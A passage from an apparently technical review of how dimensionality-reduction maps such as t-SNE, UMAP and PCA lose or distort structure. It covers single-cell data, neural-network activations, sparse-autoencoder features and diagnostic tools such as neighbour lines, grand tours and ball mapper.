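They measured neighbour loss on several datasets of mouse cells by comparing each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the original gene measurements with its 30 nearest on the map. They used the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the number of shared neighbours divided by the number of points in at least one of the two lists. The average distance was consistently above 0.7, which for two lists of 30 means that recall was below about 0.46. The loss was generally greater for larger datasets. Many neighbours were already lost before the flattening,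 in the usual first step of reducing the data to 50 dimensions by PCA.

The arrangement of whole cell types was unreliable too. For each type, Chari and Pachter ranked the other types by distance and compared the ranking on the map with the original one using Kendall's correlation, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The correlation was at most 0.4, so no more than about 70% of the pairs were in the right order. In groups of cells that were originally almost equally far apart, the ratio of the longest to the shortest distance grew between 4-fold and 200-fold on the map.

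In the best-known part of the paper, Chari and Pachter trained a neural network called Picasso to arrange cells in any chosen shape. To make an elephant, it assigns each cell a separate point on an elephant drawing, then balances placing the cell there against reconstructing the cell's gene activity from its position. They tested it on three datasets of 3,850 to 6,963 cells. One score compared the distances between cell types on the map with those in the original data, and another compared how spread out each type was. The elephant scored about as well as t-SNE and UMAP, and sometimes better.

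Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced these results but objected that both scores measure only distances, which t-SNE and UMAP don't try to preserve. They added four others and averaged them over five runs:

| Score on the three datasets | t-SNE and UMAP | PCA and elephant |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of the 10 nearest neighbours | above 15%, below 40% | below 5% |
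| Accuracy of cell types judged from map neighbours | above 90% | below 62% |
| Silhouette score of the cell types | higher by more than 0.3 | lower |
| Agreement between clusters on the map and cell types | higher by more than 0.25 | lower |

For datasets of this size, a recall of 15% is at least 50 times what chance would give. So the elephant isn't equivalent to a t-SNE map, and the original comparison mainly shows that two distance scores can't distinguish a useful map from an arbitrary one.

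The two groups' figures for neighbour loss are compatible, though, since t-SNE and UMAP lost more than half of the neighbours in both papers. Lause and colleagues infer from the high accuracy that the cells that replace them usually come from nearby and belong to the same cell type. But if a type contains hundreds of cells, all ten of a cell's neighbours on the map can be wrong and still have the right label. The maps therefore separated the types much better than they preserved the arrangement of cells within each type.

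The silhouette score is weaker evidence. Lause and colleagues found that it was much higher on the maps than in the original data, and suggest that preserving the original distances may be undesirable. They may be right, but impostor datasets show that t-SNE can also produce high scores from barely separated groups. In *Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking*, Rautenstrauch and Ohler warn against using the score for a related task, merging cell datasets from different experiments, where the data usually violate its assumptions.

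The cell-type labels are also a problem because they came from clustering. Chari and Pachter point out that common software uses the same neighbour graph for clustering and mapping, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. Lause and colleagues addressed this by simulating a dataset with known types, and again only t-SNE and UMAP separated them. The simulation shows that these two methods can recover real groups, but not that the labels in the original datasets were real groups.

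Lause and colleagues replied only to the elephant argument, so the findings about the order of cell types and sensitivity to settings still stand. Both sides agree that the maps distort distances and that nobody should use map coordinates in further calculations. They disagree about whether a map with these faults is a good source of hypotheses, a question no quality score can settle. A poster at the Lorne Genome Conference (2025) addressed the dispute and reported that UMAP maps preserved large-scale trends in cell development across a reasonable range of settings. It also proposed a score to print next to the map.

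### Six methods on four datasets

De Bodt and colleagues compared six methods, using default settings wherever practical. The table gives, for the four best-known methods, the recall of the ten nearest neighbours, followed by the Pearson correlation between original and map distances.

| Dataset | PCA | MDS | t-SNE | UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,822 mouse brain cells | 0.02 / 0.92 | 0.04 / 0.88 | 0.46 / 0.45 | 0.25 / 0.53 |
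| 20,272 cells from brain organoids | 0.02 / 0.88 | 0.04 / 0.89 | 0.38 / 0.67 | 0.21 / 0.64 |
| 3,450 human genomes | 0.04 / 0.83 | 0.04 / 0.70 | 0.20 / 0.68 | 0.14 / 0.46 |
| 485,859 Wikipedia paragraphs | 0.00 / 0.32 | 0.00 / 0.63 | 0.26 / 0.27 | 0.08 / 0.23 |

The PCA map of mouse brain cells had the highest distance correlation in the comparison, yet it kept only about one neighbour in fifty. On the Wikipedia paragraphs, MDS had by far the best correlation, but its map was a fuzzy cloud with no visible topics.

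The two distance measures also rank PCA and t-SNE in opposite orders. PCA had the better correlation on all four datasets, but t-SNE had the better σ-distortion on all four (0.19 to 0.34 on the mouse brain cells, where lower is better). This is probably because PCA puts some distant points almost on top of each other, which gives ratios close to zero. These ratios worsen the σ-distortion a lot, whereas the correlation depends more on the longest distances, which PCA shows well. A claim that one method "preserves distances better" is therefore incomplete without the name of the measure.

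The other two methods, Laplacian eigenmaps and PHATE, work from paths through the neighbour graph. They did best on the organoid cells, which develop gradually. Their distance correlations there were 0.73 and 0.72, higher than those of t-SNE and UMAP, though they kept far fewer neighbours than t-SNE.

For both cell datasets, de Bodt and colleagues compared the maps with data already reduced to 50 dimensions. Their scores therefore leave out any information lost in that reduction, which Chari and Pachter included by comparing with the gene measurements.

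### Why are my clusters missing?

A low score can come from the neighbour graph or from the layout, and a researcher can't tell which from the score alone. Van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, separate the two by checking the graph before the software computes the layout. If the graph doesn't connect the members of a class, the layout algorithm has no basis for placing them together.

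Their method needs labels for the expected clusters. Precision is the share of a point's total link weight that goes to points with the same label:

$$P_i=\frac{\sum_{j\in S_i}v_{ij}}{\sum_{j\in L_i}v_{ij}}$$

where *Lᵢ* contains all points linked to *i*, *Sᵢ* contains those with the same label, and *vᵢⱼ* is the weight of a link. Recall measures whether the class is connected:

$$R_i=\frac{|S_i|}{|S_i|+\alpha\,F_i+(1-\alpha)\,G_i}$$

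Here *Fᵢ* is the number of points in the same class that have no direct link to *i*, and *Gᵢ* is the number that can't be reached from *i* through any chain of links within the class. Full recall requires only that chains connect all the points in the class when α = 0, but it requires a direct link between every two of them when α = 1. Unlike neighbour recall, this recall doesn't measure positions on the map.

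Van der Hoorn and colleagues tested the measures on three separate clusters of 50 points. At a perplexity of 2, precision was 1, but recall was very low and t-SNE broke each cluster into many small clumps. At 5 and above, each cluster was connected. At 68, every point was linked to all the others in its cluster, and precision was still 1. Larger values created links between clusters, and precision fell to 0.92 at a perplexity of 80 and 0.37 at 149.

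They then mapped 19,029 nerve-fibre paths in the brain, each described by 40 numbers and belonging to one of eight bundles. At the default perplexity of 30, t-SNE split the bundles into fragments. A search for the best balance of precision and recall (with α = 0) gave a perplexity of 606. One bundle still wasn't fully connected, and repeating the search for that bundle alone gave 1,331. At that setting, other bundles moved close together, so no single perplexity suited all eight.

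UMAP produced another kind of error on the same data. One run split a bundle into two parts with another bundle between them, while a second run with the same settings kept it in one piece. The graph connected the whole bundle, so the layout caused the split. A silhouette score also showed that one map was worse, but it did not show the reason.

A researcher who tunes the perplexity until the expected classes appear cannot treat their appearance as a discovery. The method is safer for explaining why a known class is missing, or for checking a split that someone has already noticed.

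### Few scores for maps of activations

Few published maps of network activations seem to come with any of these scores. One exception is *Dendrites endow artificial neural networks with accurate, robust and parameter-efficient learning* (2024), which reports trustworthiness for t-SNE maps of hidden layers, made from 2,000 test inputs at a perplexity of 50. It also reports the neighbourhood hit, which measures how well the classes separate on the map. *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks with Topographic Activation Maps* (2022) scores several layouts over 100 trials, but with its own measures of smoothness and fragmentation. UMAP followed by a further optimisation step scored best overall, but these measures don't show how many neighbours the map preserved.

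The closest substitute for activations in the comparison by de Bodt and colleagues is the set of Wikipedia paragraphs, for which t-SNE lost 74% of the ten nearest neighbours and UMAP lost 92%. Another layer or model could give quite different figures, but without a measurement there is no reason to assume that a map of activations keeps most neighbours.

### Repeating the map

A researcher can also run the software again with a different random seed and compute the neighbour recall between the two maps, without comparing either to the original vectors. Rotating or flipping a map doesn't affect this number, so the maps needn't have the same orientation. Chari and Pachter made each map three times for their neighbour counts, and *Local Neighborhood Instability in Parametric Projections* averages its scores over ten runs.

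Changing the settings is a stricter test. Chari and Pachter mapped cells from embryos grown inside and outside the womb, and some populations seemed to exist in only one group. Such differences could disappear when they changed the number of neighbours. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Topic Models and Dimensionality Reduction Methods* varies perplexity from 5 to 50 in steps of 5 and UMAP's minimum distance from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. For a single map, a few widely spaced values would be enough to reveal a pattern that depends on one setting.

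Subsampling tests whether a pattern depends on particular inputs. The researcher draws two random samples, each with 80% of the activations, and makes a map from each. The samples have about 64% of the full set in common, and the researcher can compare the neighbours of these shared points on the two maps. Small groups are the most likely to change, since a sample may leave out two or three activations from a group of eight.

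Agreement between runs doesn't prove that a map is accurate. PCA gives the same map every time, but its map of the mouse brain cells loses 98% of the neighbours. Repeated t-SNE runs may also agree about the positions of distant clusters only because they all started from the same PCA layout.

### Mapping shuffled data

A researcher can also map data with the structure removed, most simply by shuffling each coordinate's values separately across the inputs. Every neuron keeps the same set of values, but shuffling breaks up the combinations that made one activation resemble another. If the shuffled map has equally distinct clumps, the clumps on the real map aren't evidence of the structure that shuffling removed.

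Suppose a researcher computes one number, such as the silhouette score of the clusters a program finds on the map, for the real data and for 19 shuffled copies. If the real data were no different from the copies, the real data would have the highest score only 1 time in 20. The clustering program must run again on each copy, because reusing the clusters chosen on the real map would favor the real data.

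Almost any trained layer will pass this test, because the outputs of its neurons are correlated and shuffling removes all correlation. Passing shows that the activations have some structure, but not that they form separate clusters. A better comparison when testing for clusters is a single random cloud with the same mean and covariance as the activations. It keeps the correlations between pairs of neurons but has no clusters.

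In a related test, Chari and Pachter fitted UMAP to a set of cells and then used it to place random, evenly spread points on the same map. The random points took on a structure much like that of the cells. So if new activations are added to an existing UMAP map this way and land in a known cluster, that is weak evidence that they belong there.

### What an average score hides

All the scores for whole maps are averages, so they can hide errors, which often gather in a few places. Suppose a map of 10,000 activations has a recall of 0 for a rare group of 200 and 0.50 for the rest. The average recall is 0.49. If trustworthiness is 0.5 for the rare group, about what random placement would give, and 0.99 for the rest, the average is still 0.98.

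*Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* compares the problem to a world map, which works well for most travellers but not for someone going to Antarctica.

Averaging scores within each class first helps if the badly placed points share a label. Van der Hoorn and colleagues do this so that large classes don't dominate. Even so, their map with a perplexity of 606 scored 0.95 out of 1 overall while one bundle scored clearly worse, which they noticed when they coloured the map by score. Unexpected groups have no label, so class averages can't reveal them.

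De Bodt and colleagues recommend developing software that shows how quality varies across a map, for instance by colouring each point according to its own score. For neighbour recall, that score is the share of the point's *k* nearest neighbours in the original data that are still among its *k* nearest on the map. With ten neighbours the score can take only eleven values, so a whole region of low scores deserves more attention than a single low-scoring point.

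It helps to colour false neighbours and lost neighbours on separate copies of the map, because they call for different corrections. If a cluster has many false neighbours, its members may have little in common, and an image averaged over them could be misleading. A cluster with many lost neighbours may belong to a larger group that continues elsewhere on the map. The map of lost neighbours would also show points along a tear, even if the clusters on both sides looked compact and complete.

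The colours still depend on the distance measure that defined the original neighbours. A map that groups activations by strength can score well everywhere by Euclidean distance, even if the researcher wanted to know which patterns the activations represent. Chari and Pachter therefore repeated many of their measurements with another distance, the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates, and got similar results. For activations, computing the scores with both Euclidean distance and cosine similarity would show whether a region is badly placed by both measures or only one.

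## What does a flat map hide about how a network encodes information?

An activation vector usually combines many features, but a flat map gives it a single position. The vector for one patch of a photograph might represent fur, grass and a curved edge at different strengths. Even if the map kept all of that vector's neighbours, it wouldn't show which features made them similar. Scores such as neighbour recall can't detect this loss because they compare whole vectors, not individual features.

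### Many features, one position

Suppose a layer encodes ten independent yes/no features, each as a vector of length 1 at right angles to the others. An activation is the sum of the vectors for the features present, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible activations, one for each combination of features. The squared distance between two of them is the number of features in which they differ. Each combination therefore has ten nearest neighbours at distance 1, one for each feature that could be switched on or off. These ten are √2 apart from one another, so if only combinations that differ in a single feature count as neighbours, no two of the ten are neighbours of each other. By the six-neighbour argument, any flat map must lose neighbours or add false ones around every combination.

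The layout has to favour some features over others. One fairly good layout is a 32 × 32 grid in which five features determine the column and the other five the row. The columns and rows can follow an order called a Gray code, so that adjacent positions always differ in exactly one feature. Even then, at most four of a combination's ten neighbours are next to it on the grid.

In the standard Gray code, one feature is absent from the left half of the grid and present throughout the right half, so a reader would easily notice it. But switching it on moves an activation in the leftmost column to the rightmost, while an activation just left of the middle moves only one column. Another feature appears in stripes two columns wide. Switching it on or off always moves an activation to an adjacent column, but a reader would probably mistake the stripes for noise.

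PCA is more consistent because its map coordinates are weighted sums, so switching on a feature moves every activation by the same distance in the same direction. But if the ten features vary equally, the first two axes keep only 20% of the variance. If those axes happen to match two of the features, the map has only four dots, each representing 256 combinations of features.

When features differ, PCA favours strong and common ones. A feature whose direction has length *s* and which is present in a share *p* of the inputs has a variance of

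$$s^2\,p(1-p)$$

A feature present in 1% of the inputs therefore has about a twenty-fifth of the variance of an equally strong one present in half of them. The rarer feature would have to be about five times as strong to influence the axes as much.

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter and colleagues compare neurons to the letters of the alphabet and common activations to words. They concede that an atlas, which samples the words a network actually uses, "completely lose[s] the original compositional structure". It therefore gives little help in thinking about new combinations, and it can't show many of the connections between its regions. For example, an atlas might have one cell for dogs on grass and another for cats on snow, but their positions wouldn't tell a reader what activation to expect for a dog on snow.

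### Maps of feature directions

Maps of sparse-autoencoder features avoid part of this problem, because each point represents one feature instead of a combination. But these maps are informative only if related features have similar directions, which is often not the case.

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, studied Geneformer and scGPT, two models trained on the gene activity of single cells. For Geneformer, whose activation vectors have 1,152 numbers, Kendiukhov trained a sparse autoencoder with 4,608 features on each of the 18 layers. UMAP maps of the feature directions, made with cosine distance, were structureless clouds. Kendiukhov attributes this to the directions being almost perpendicular, with a mean pairwise cosine similarity of 0.0007.

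The mean is weak evidence for this, because positive and negative similarities cancel out. If half the features pointed one way and half the opposite way, the mean would also be almost zero, even though the features formed two perfect clusters. The mean absolute similarity, which is more informative, was between 0.033 and 0.040 in Geneformer, depending on the layer, compared with about 0.024 for random directions in 1,152 dimensions.

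Even these averages don't fully explain the clouds, because UMAP uses only each point's nearest neighbours. Among 4,608 random directions, a typical direction would have a cosine similarity of about 0.11 with its nearest neighbour and 0.08 with its fifteenth-nearest. If real features resemble these random directions, tiny differences determine which features count as neighbours, and there is little structure for the map to show.

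The features did have structure of another kind. Kendiukhov linked features that were active together more often than chance would predict, using the pointwise mutual information

$$\text{PMI}(i,j)=\log_2\frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}$$

where *P*(*i*) is how often feature *i* is active and *P*(*i*, *j*) is how often both are. If two features are each active 1% of the time, chance would make them coincide 0.01% of the time. If they coincide 0.08% of the time, their PMI is 3.

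A clustering program found 141 groups in the resulting graphs, 6 to 12 per layer. The first layer's groups included ones for cell division, immune signalling and metabolism. But the directions of features in the same group were only 0.075 standard deviations more similar than those of features in different groups, so the map of directions could not show the groups.

This is less surprising given how the autoencoder is trained. If two features were nearly always active together and also pointed the same way, one feature could replace both, and training penalises unnecessary activity. Kendiukhov also warns against reading too much into the groups. So few groups cover at least 96% of the features in each layer that two features can easily share one without being closely related.

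Kendiukhov also compared the features with the 50 main axes of the activations, found by a method closely related to PCA. Only 0.2% of the features had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with any axis, and Kendiukhov describes the rest as invisible to such methods. Geometry explains most of this result. An axis can have a similarity above 0.7 with at most two features that are perpendicular to each other, because the squared similarities can't add up to more than 1. If a layer's features are nearly perpendicular, 50 axes can match only about 100 of the 4,608, or 2%. "Invisible" is too strong, because a feature that matches no single axis may still affect positions along several, but a reader could not identify it from two axes.

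### Choosing a distance that groups related features

A different distance measure can reveal families of features that cosine distance misses. In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, Gorton (2024) studied an early layer of InceptionV1, where many features respond to the same pattern at different angles. Gorton showed the network 32 versions of each image, at 16 rotations with and without a mirror flip. A group crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder, then learned features that predict the network's activations on all 32 versions from its activations on the original.

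To compare two features, Gorton tried all 32 rotations and flips of one and used the highest cosine similarity with the other, so a detector for curves that open upward and one for curves that open to the left count as nearly identical. A UMAP map based on this measure showed distinct clusters of features that largely matched families researchers had already described. A map from an ordinary sparse autoencoder showed some structure within families such as curve detectors, but the boundaries between families were much less clear.

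Much of the improvement could come from the distance measure, which ignores orientation, because the second map used plain cosine similarity instead. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the crosscoder itself learns clearer families. Gorton also judged the maps by eye. Measuring how well the known families separate in the original distances, with and without the 32 comparisons, would show whether the improvement comes from the crosscoder or the distance measure.

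The better-looking map also hides orientation, which the other map could show. If orientation doesn't affect the distances between features, a reader can't tell from a feature's position which way its curve points.

### Does scatter mean superposition?

Superposition occurs when a network encodes more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions. *Beyond Accuracy* uses maps to look for it in two versions of ALBERT, a small language model, trained to detect suicidal ideation. One learned from Reddit posts, and the other from a mixture of Reddit posts and synthetic posts covering more topics. The researchers assigned each autoencoder feature to the topic on which it was most active on average, then highlighted one topic's features at a time on a UMAP map of the feature directions.

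Topics such as immigration had only a few scattered features in the first model but more in the second, often in compact regions. The researchers suggest that scattered features indicate stronger superposition and respond to several topics, while features in compact groups are more specialised.

How tightly a topic's features cluster on the map doesn't show how clear their meanings are. For example, one feature might respond only to posts about visas, another only to posts about learning a new language, and a third only to posts about missing one's home country. All three have clear meanings and belong to immigration, but they may be far apart on the map if their directions are perpendicular. A compact group, on the other hand, could consist of features that all respond equally to bullying and family problems. The researchers acknowledge that scatter can reflect real subtopics.

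Features in superposition interfere with each other when their directions overlap, and similar directions overlap more than perpendicular ones. A compact group may therefore have more interference among its features than a scattered one. Scattered immigration features could still overlap with features for other topics, but the map can't show how much, because UMAP puts a feature near its closest neighbours even if they are almost perpendicular to it. Measuring the overlap requires the cosine similarities between the features' directions.

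The rule for assigning topics also hides how specialised a feature is. A feature with an average activation of 0.51 on anxiety and 0.50 on anger gets the same colour as one that responds only to anxiety. A researcher could tell them apart by comparing each feature's activity across all the topics, without using the map.

The researchers also compared the average feature activity on posts about each topic with that on unrelated Reddit posts. For immigration, the cosine distance between the two averages was 0.015 in the first model and 0.199 in the second. The distance also rose for most other topics, but fell slightly for hopelessness and unemployment. This comparison is better evidence than the maps that the extra training data changed the model. However, the topic posts were synthetic and the unrelated posts were not. Because the second model was trained on synthetic posts, some of the increase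 may come from recognising synthetic writing. The comparison also doesn't measure how well the topics separate from one another.

### Circles for days and months

Sometimes a network does encode information in a shape with few dimensions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for such shapes in two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They grouped autoencoder features with similar directions, then rebuilt the activations using only the features in one group. For some groups, the results formed circles, with the days of the week or the months of the year in calendar order.

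A circle needs two dimensions, so no single feature can represent it. The autoencoder uses several features that point to different parts of the circle. These features might appear on a map of feature directions as a small clump that doesn't show the calendar order.

An ordinary PCA map could also miss the circle. Engels and colleagues usually saw it most clearly in the second and third principal components, because the first mostly tracked how strongly the group was active. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reports a similar result in Llama-3.1-8B. With sentences that gave a clock time and a day, the first component mostly encoded the time, and the circle of days was in the second and third, so a map of the first two components would have shown the circle from the side.

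To test whether language models use the circle, Engels and colleagues asked them questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. As the model processed each question, they moved the activation for "Monday" to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the questions. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole activation, so the circle's plane contained most of the information about the day that the model needed.

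The experiment was necessary because having a circle doesn't show that a model can calculate with it. GPT-2 also has circles for days and months, but it answered only 8 of 49 questions about days and 10 of 144 about months correctly, while random guessing would get about 7 and 12. The theorem by Karkada and colleagues implies that the way months occur together in text can be enough to produce a loop.

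### Does the model calculate by moving around the circle?

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B adds six months to August by first adding 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same mechanism as for ordinary sums, and later converting 14 to February. It does not move halfway around the circle of months, as one might assume.

The researchers tested this by copying part of an activation from one question to another. When they copied the result from "six months after August" into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. Over 60% of such transfers produced either the predicted sum or a number exactly 100 higher, and none produced the name of a month. When they copied the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model answered February. The model combined the two numbers in layer 18, but the researchers couldn't reliably find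 a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25.

The addition also involves circles. Feucht and colleagues found that these circles have periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers, rather than 7 or 12. They identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of those in that part of the layer, that do the addition for months, days, hours and plain numbers alike.

These results are compatible with those of Engels and colleagues. Moving an activation around the circle changes the starting day in the model's calculation, which changes the answer however the model calculates it. The experiment showed that the model reads the starting day from the circle, but not that it reaches the answer by rotation. A map could show the calendar order perfectly and still suggest the wrong method of calculation.

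### What lies between the days?

Researchers often draw a smooth curve through a few average activations, such as the circle through the days of the week. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested whether following such curves affects a model's answers. They changed activations in a late layer of Llama 3.1 8B step by step. When they followed the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. When they followed a straight line instead, the probability jumped between days that aren't adjacent, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any day.

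They also compared distances between activations with distances between the model's answers, measured along a similar curve. For months, the correlation was 0.89 with activation distances measured along the curve and 0.53 with straight-line distances. For people's ages, it was 0.999 and 0.36. Part of this advantage arises because distances measured along the same sequence both grow with the number of steps. The experiments that changed the activations are stronger evidence, but the comparison shows that a projection can reproduce straight-line distances well and still misrepresent how much a model's answers differ.

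It is less clear that the model uses the points between two days. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Tuesday" moves the activation slightly towards Monday and "very late" moves it towards Wednesday, which suggests a continuous scale of time. Gupta and colleagues saw similar shifts, but the largest for a clock time was 6.3 degrees, while adjacent days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change in a direction outside the circle's plane shifted the prediction by one to two hours.

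Gupta and colleagues also moved activations around the circle in layer 2. The model's output changed little near each day and rapidly between days, as if there were seven separate states. Moving activations in layer 28, as Wurgaft and colleagues had done, changed the output more smoothly, probably because that layer is close to the output. For sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activations mostly moved inward from one of the two days instead of settling between them.

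Gupta and colleagues caution that the link between such stable regions and meaningful states is not fully understood, and that days are separate categories to begin with. A concept such as colour might behave differently. On a map, a smooth line through average activations may pass through points that no input reaches.

The circle can disappear on a map of ordinary text. Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 short excerpts that ended with the name of a day. In the plane of the circle, the activations for each day were so scattered that they overlapped with those for other days. The researchers then ended the same preceding words with each of the seven days. Changing the context mostly shifted the whole circle without rotating it. Subtracting the average of the seven versions left seven distinct clusters and reduced the scatter from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius. The effects of the day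 and its context roughly added up, but a map that gave each activation a single position would have mixed them.

Models can also transform curves in ways that depend on angles in the full space. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts when to start a new line in text of fixed width. The model represents the number of characters so far on a curve. Attention heads twist such curves to estimate how much room is left, and the model arranges the estimates at right angles so that a linear boundary can separate "break the line" from "continue". Interventions in the model confirmed this account, and the study also found character sequences that disrupt the counting. A t-SNE or UMAP map might place similar counts close together, but it would not preserve the right angles that make it possible to separate the two options.

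### When a few coordinates dominate

A map may also mostly reflect a few coordinates of each activation vector. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) reports that one to five coordinates often dominated both cosine similarity and Euclidean distance in the language models tested. These "rogue dimensions" were strongly related to a word's position in the text and to punctuation, but they did not dominate the models' behaviour to the same extent.

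Suppose an activation vector has 768 coordinates. One is always 100, and the others vary randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Two unrelated vectors then have a cosine similarity of about

$$\frac{100^2}{100^2+767}\approx 0.93$$

although they have nothing in common except the large coordinate. A constant value cancels out in Euclidean distance, but if the large coordinate varies with a standard deviation of 40, it accounts for about 68% of the average squared distance. A Euclidean map might then group words by their position in the text, and a reader could look for shared meanings that aren't there.

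To check for this, a researcher can divide each coordinate's variance by the total variance. If one coordinate has a large share, it is worth making a second map without that coordinate. Cosine similarity also depends on each coordinate's average, so a researcher using it should look for coordinates that are far from zero on every input.

### Small distances with large effects

Even an accurate map of the distances between activations would not show which differences the network uses. Suppose two activations differ by 10 in one direction, and another two differ by 0.1 in a second direction. If a neuron in the next layer has a weight of 0 for the first direction and 50 for the second, the large difference has no effect on its input, while the small one changes it by 5. On the map, the second pair could nearly overlap.

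The only way to find out is to change the activation and observe the result. Kendiukhov did this for 50 features in one layer of Geneformer, setting each to zero. For the typical feature, the model's predictions changed about 2.4 times as much for genes related to the feature's label as for other genes. The same test on scGPT showed no such preference, even though its features formed similar groups. But that test used a constant value instead of real gene activity, so it may underestimate the effect.

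A well-organised set of features can also make a model seem to have learned more than it has. Many of Geneformer's features correspond to known biological processes. Kendiukhov tested whether they also capture which genes control which others, using data from cells in which experimenters had suppressed a single gene. Suppressing a gene changed at least one feature in 92 of 100 cases, but the changes matched a regulatory gene's known targets for only 3 of 48 such genes. The true number may be higher, because the database of known targets is incomplete. Still, the results suggest that the model mainly learned which genes tend to be active together.

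## What can be shown beside a flat map to recover lost structure?

The software that displays a map usually still has the original vectors and can use them to show some of what the map has lost, though this takes more of the reader's time or adds settings to choose.

### Lines to the true neighbours

The most direct remedy is to draw lines on the map from a point to its neighbours in the original space. *Emblaze* (Sivaraman, Wu and Perer, 2022) describes a tool that does this when the user points at a dot. The longer the lines, the farther from the point the map has placed its neighbours. The user can also select everything within a chosen radius of a point in the original space, wherever the map has put it.

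For a selected group, the tool lists the neighbours of all the members, with a bar showing how many members have each neighbour. If five of ten selected patches have fur neighbours and the other five have grass neighbours, a combined list without bars could make it look as if all ten were close to both.

The lines restore the neighbour lists exactly, but only for the points the user examines. Drawing 15 neighbours for each of 10,000 points would take up to 150,000 lines and cover the map. When Sivaraman and colleagues interviewed nine specialists, several relied heavily on neighbour lists, but others who worked with larger models and datasets found them too time-consuming. Colouring each point by its neighbour recall can show the user which points to examine first. The lines also don't show how close the neighbours are, so it helps to print the distance beside each line.

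### Rotating the data with a grand tour

A film of a spinning wire sculpture shows its shape better than a single photograph. The grand tour, which Asimov published in 1985, does the same with many-dimensional data. The software multiplies each vector *xᵢ* by a rotation matrix *G*(*t*) that changes smoothly over time, and plots the first two coordinates of the result:

$$y_i(t)=\text{first two coordinates of } x_i\,G(t)$$

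Like a PCA map, each frame of the tour can shrink distances but never stretch them. If two dots overlap in one frame and are separated in another, their activations are therefore at least as far apart as the dots in the second frame. This means the tour can reveal differences that a single PCA map hides, without introducing the gaps that t-SNE can create.

The main cost is time, because there are far too many views to watch. In a view chosen at random from a space of *p* dimensions, two given activations appear at least half their true distance apart with a probability of

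$$\left(\frac34\right)^{(p-2)/2}$$

The chance that a random two-dimensional projection shows the difference between two given points at half its true length or more is 87% in three dimensions, 15% in fifteen and about 10⁻³² in 512. Someone watching a random tour, which is an animation of such projections, through a whole layer would probably never see a particular difference clearly.

A planned tour shortens the search by rotating smoothly between a few chosen views. *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour* (2021) does this with views chosen for particular classes. However, in high dimensions, a search for a view that separates classes will nearly always succeed. With 100 activations in 512 dimensions, some view will almost certainly separate any two groups completely, even groups picked at random.

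### Keeping more than three dimensions

UMAP can also lay out points in more than three dimensions. In *Comparing Deep Neural Nets with UMAP Tour*, Li and Scheidegger (2021) used it to reduce each layer's activations to 15 dimensions and then viewed the result with a grand tour. Fifteen dimensions can hold 16 equidistant points, while the plane can hold only three. A point can also have at least 30 separate neighbours in 15 dimensions (one in each direction along each axis), compared with five in the plane.

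Li and Scheidegger demonstrate the benefit of a four-dimensional layout with a Klein bottle, a closed surface that passes through itself in three dimensions but not in four. UMAP tore the surface in a three-dimensional layout but kept it in one piece in a four-dimensional one. Any single three-dimensional view of the four-dimensional layout still shows a false crossing, so the viewer has to watch the layout rotate to see that the surface doesn't meet itself there.

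They also tested how many dimensions UMAP needs for activations from GoogLeNet (InceptionV1). In one late layer, with 40,768 numbers per image, UMAP's loss fell considerably between two and four dimensions, fell a little more up to eight, and then levelled off. In the output layer, it was still falling at 19 dimensions, the most they tried. This suggests that two dimensions are too few for either layer. The evidence is indirect because a lower loss does not guarantee that more neighbours stay close together. Neighbour recall at each number of dimensions would be a better measure.

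The tour can't restore what UMAP has already discarded, such as the distances between clusters. PCA would keep more of that information, but Li and Scheidegger argue that a large layer needs too many principal components for smooth animation in a web browser. They give examples of what the tool can display but did not test whether people read a rotating 15-dimensional cloud of points correctly.

### Graphs of overlapping neighbourhoods

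A graph can show which groups of activations are close without relying on their positions on the screen. *TopoAct* (Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2019) builds such graphs for InceptionV1 with a method called mapper. It sorts the activation vectors by length into overlapping ranges and clusters the vectors in each range separately. Each cluster becomes a node, and a link joins any two clusters that share a vector. *TopoAct* then computes images for the nodes, much as an activation atlas does for its cells. Unlike an atlas cell, each node contains activations that are close together in the original space.

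The result depends on the number used to sort the activations, the ranges that number is divided into, and the clustering program. Because Rathore and colleagues sorted activations by length, two that point in the same direction but differ greatly in length can't be in the same node.

Ball mapper, a later variant, needs fewer settings. In its basic form, it works as follows:

1. Choose a radius.
2. Pick a point that no ball covers yet, and put every point within the radius of it into a new ball.
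3. Repeat until the balls cover all the points.
4. Draw one node for each ball, and link two nodes if their balls share a point.

Suppose the activations for the twelve months lie on a circle, and each ball is just large enough to include the months on either side of its center. Six balls are centered on every second month, starting with January. Each ball shares a month with the next, as the January and March balls share February, and the November ball shares December with the January ball. The graph is therefore a closed loop, and it shows the circle that a t-SNE map might cut open.

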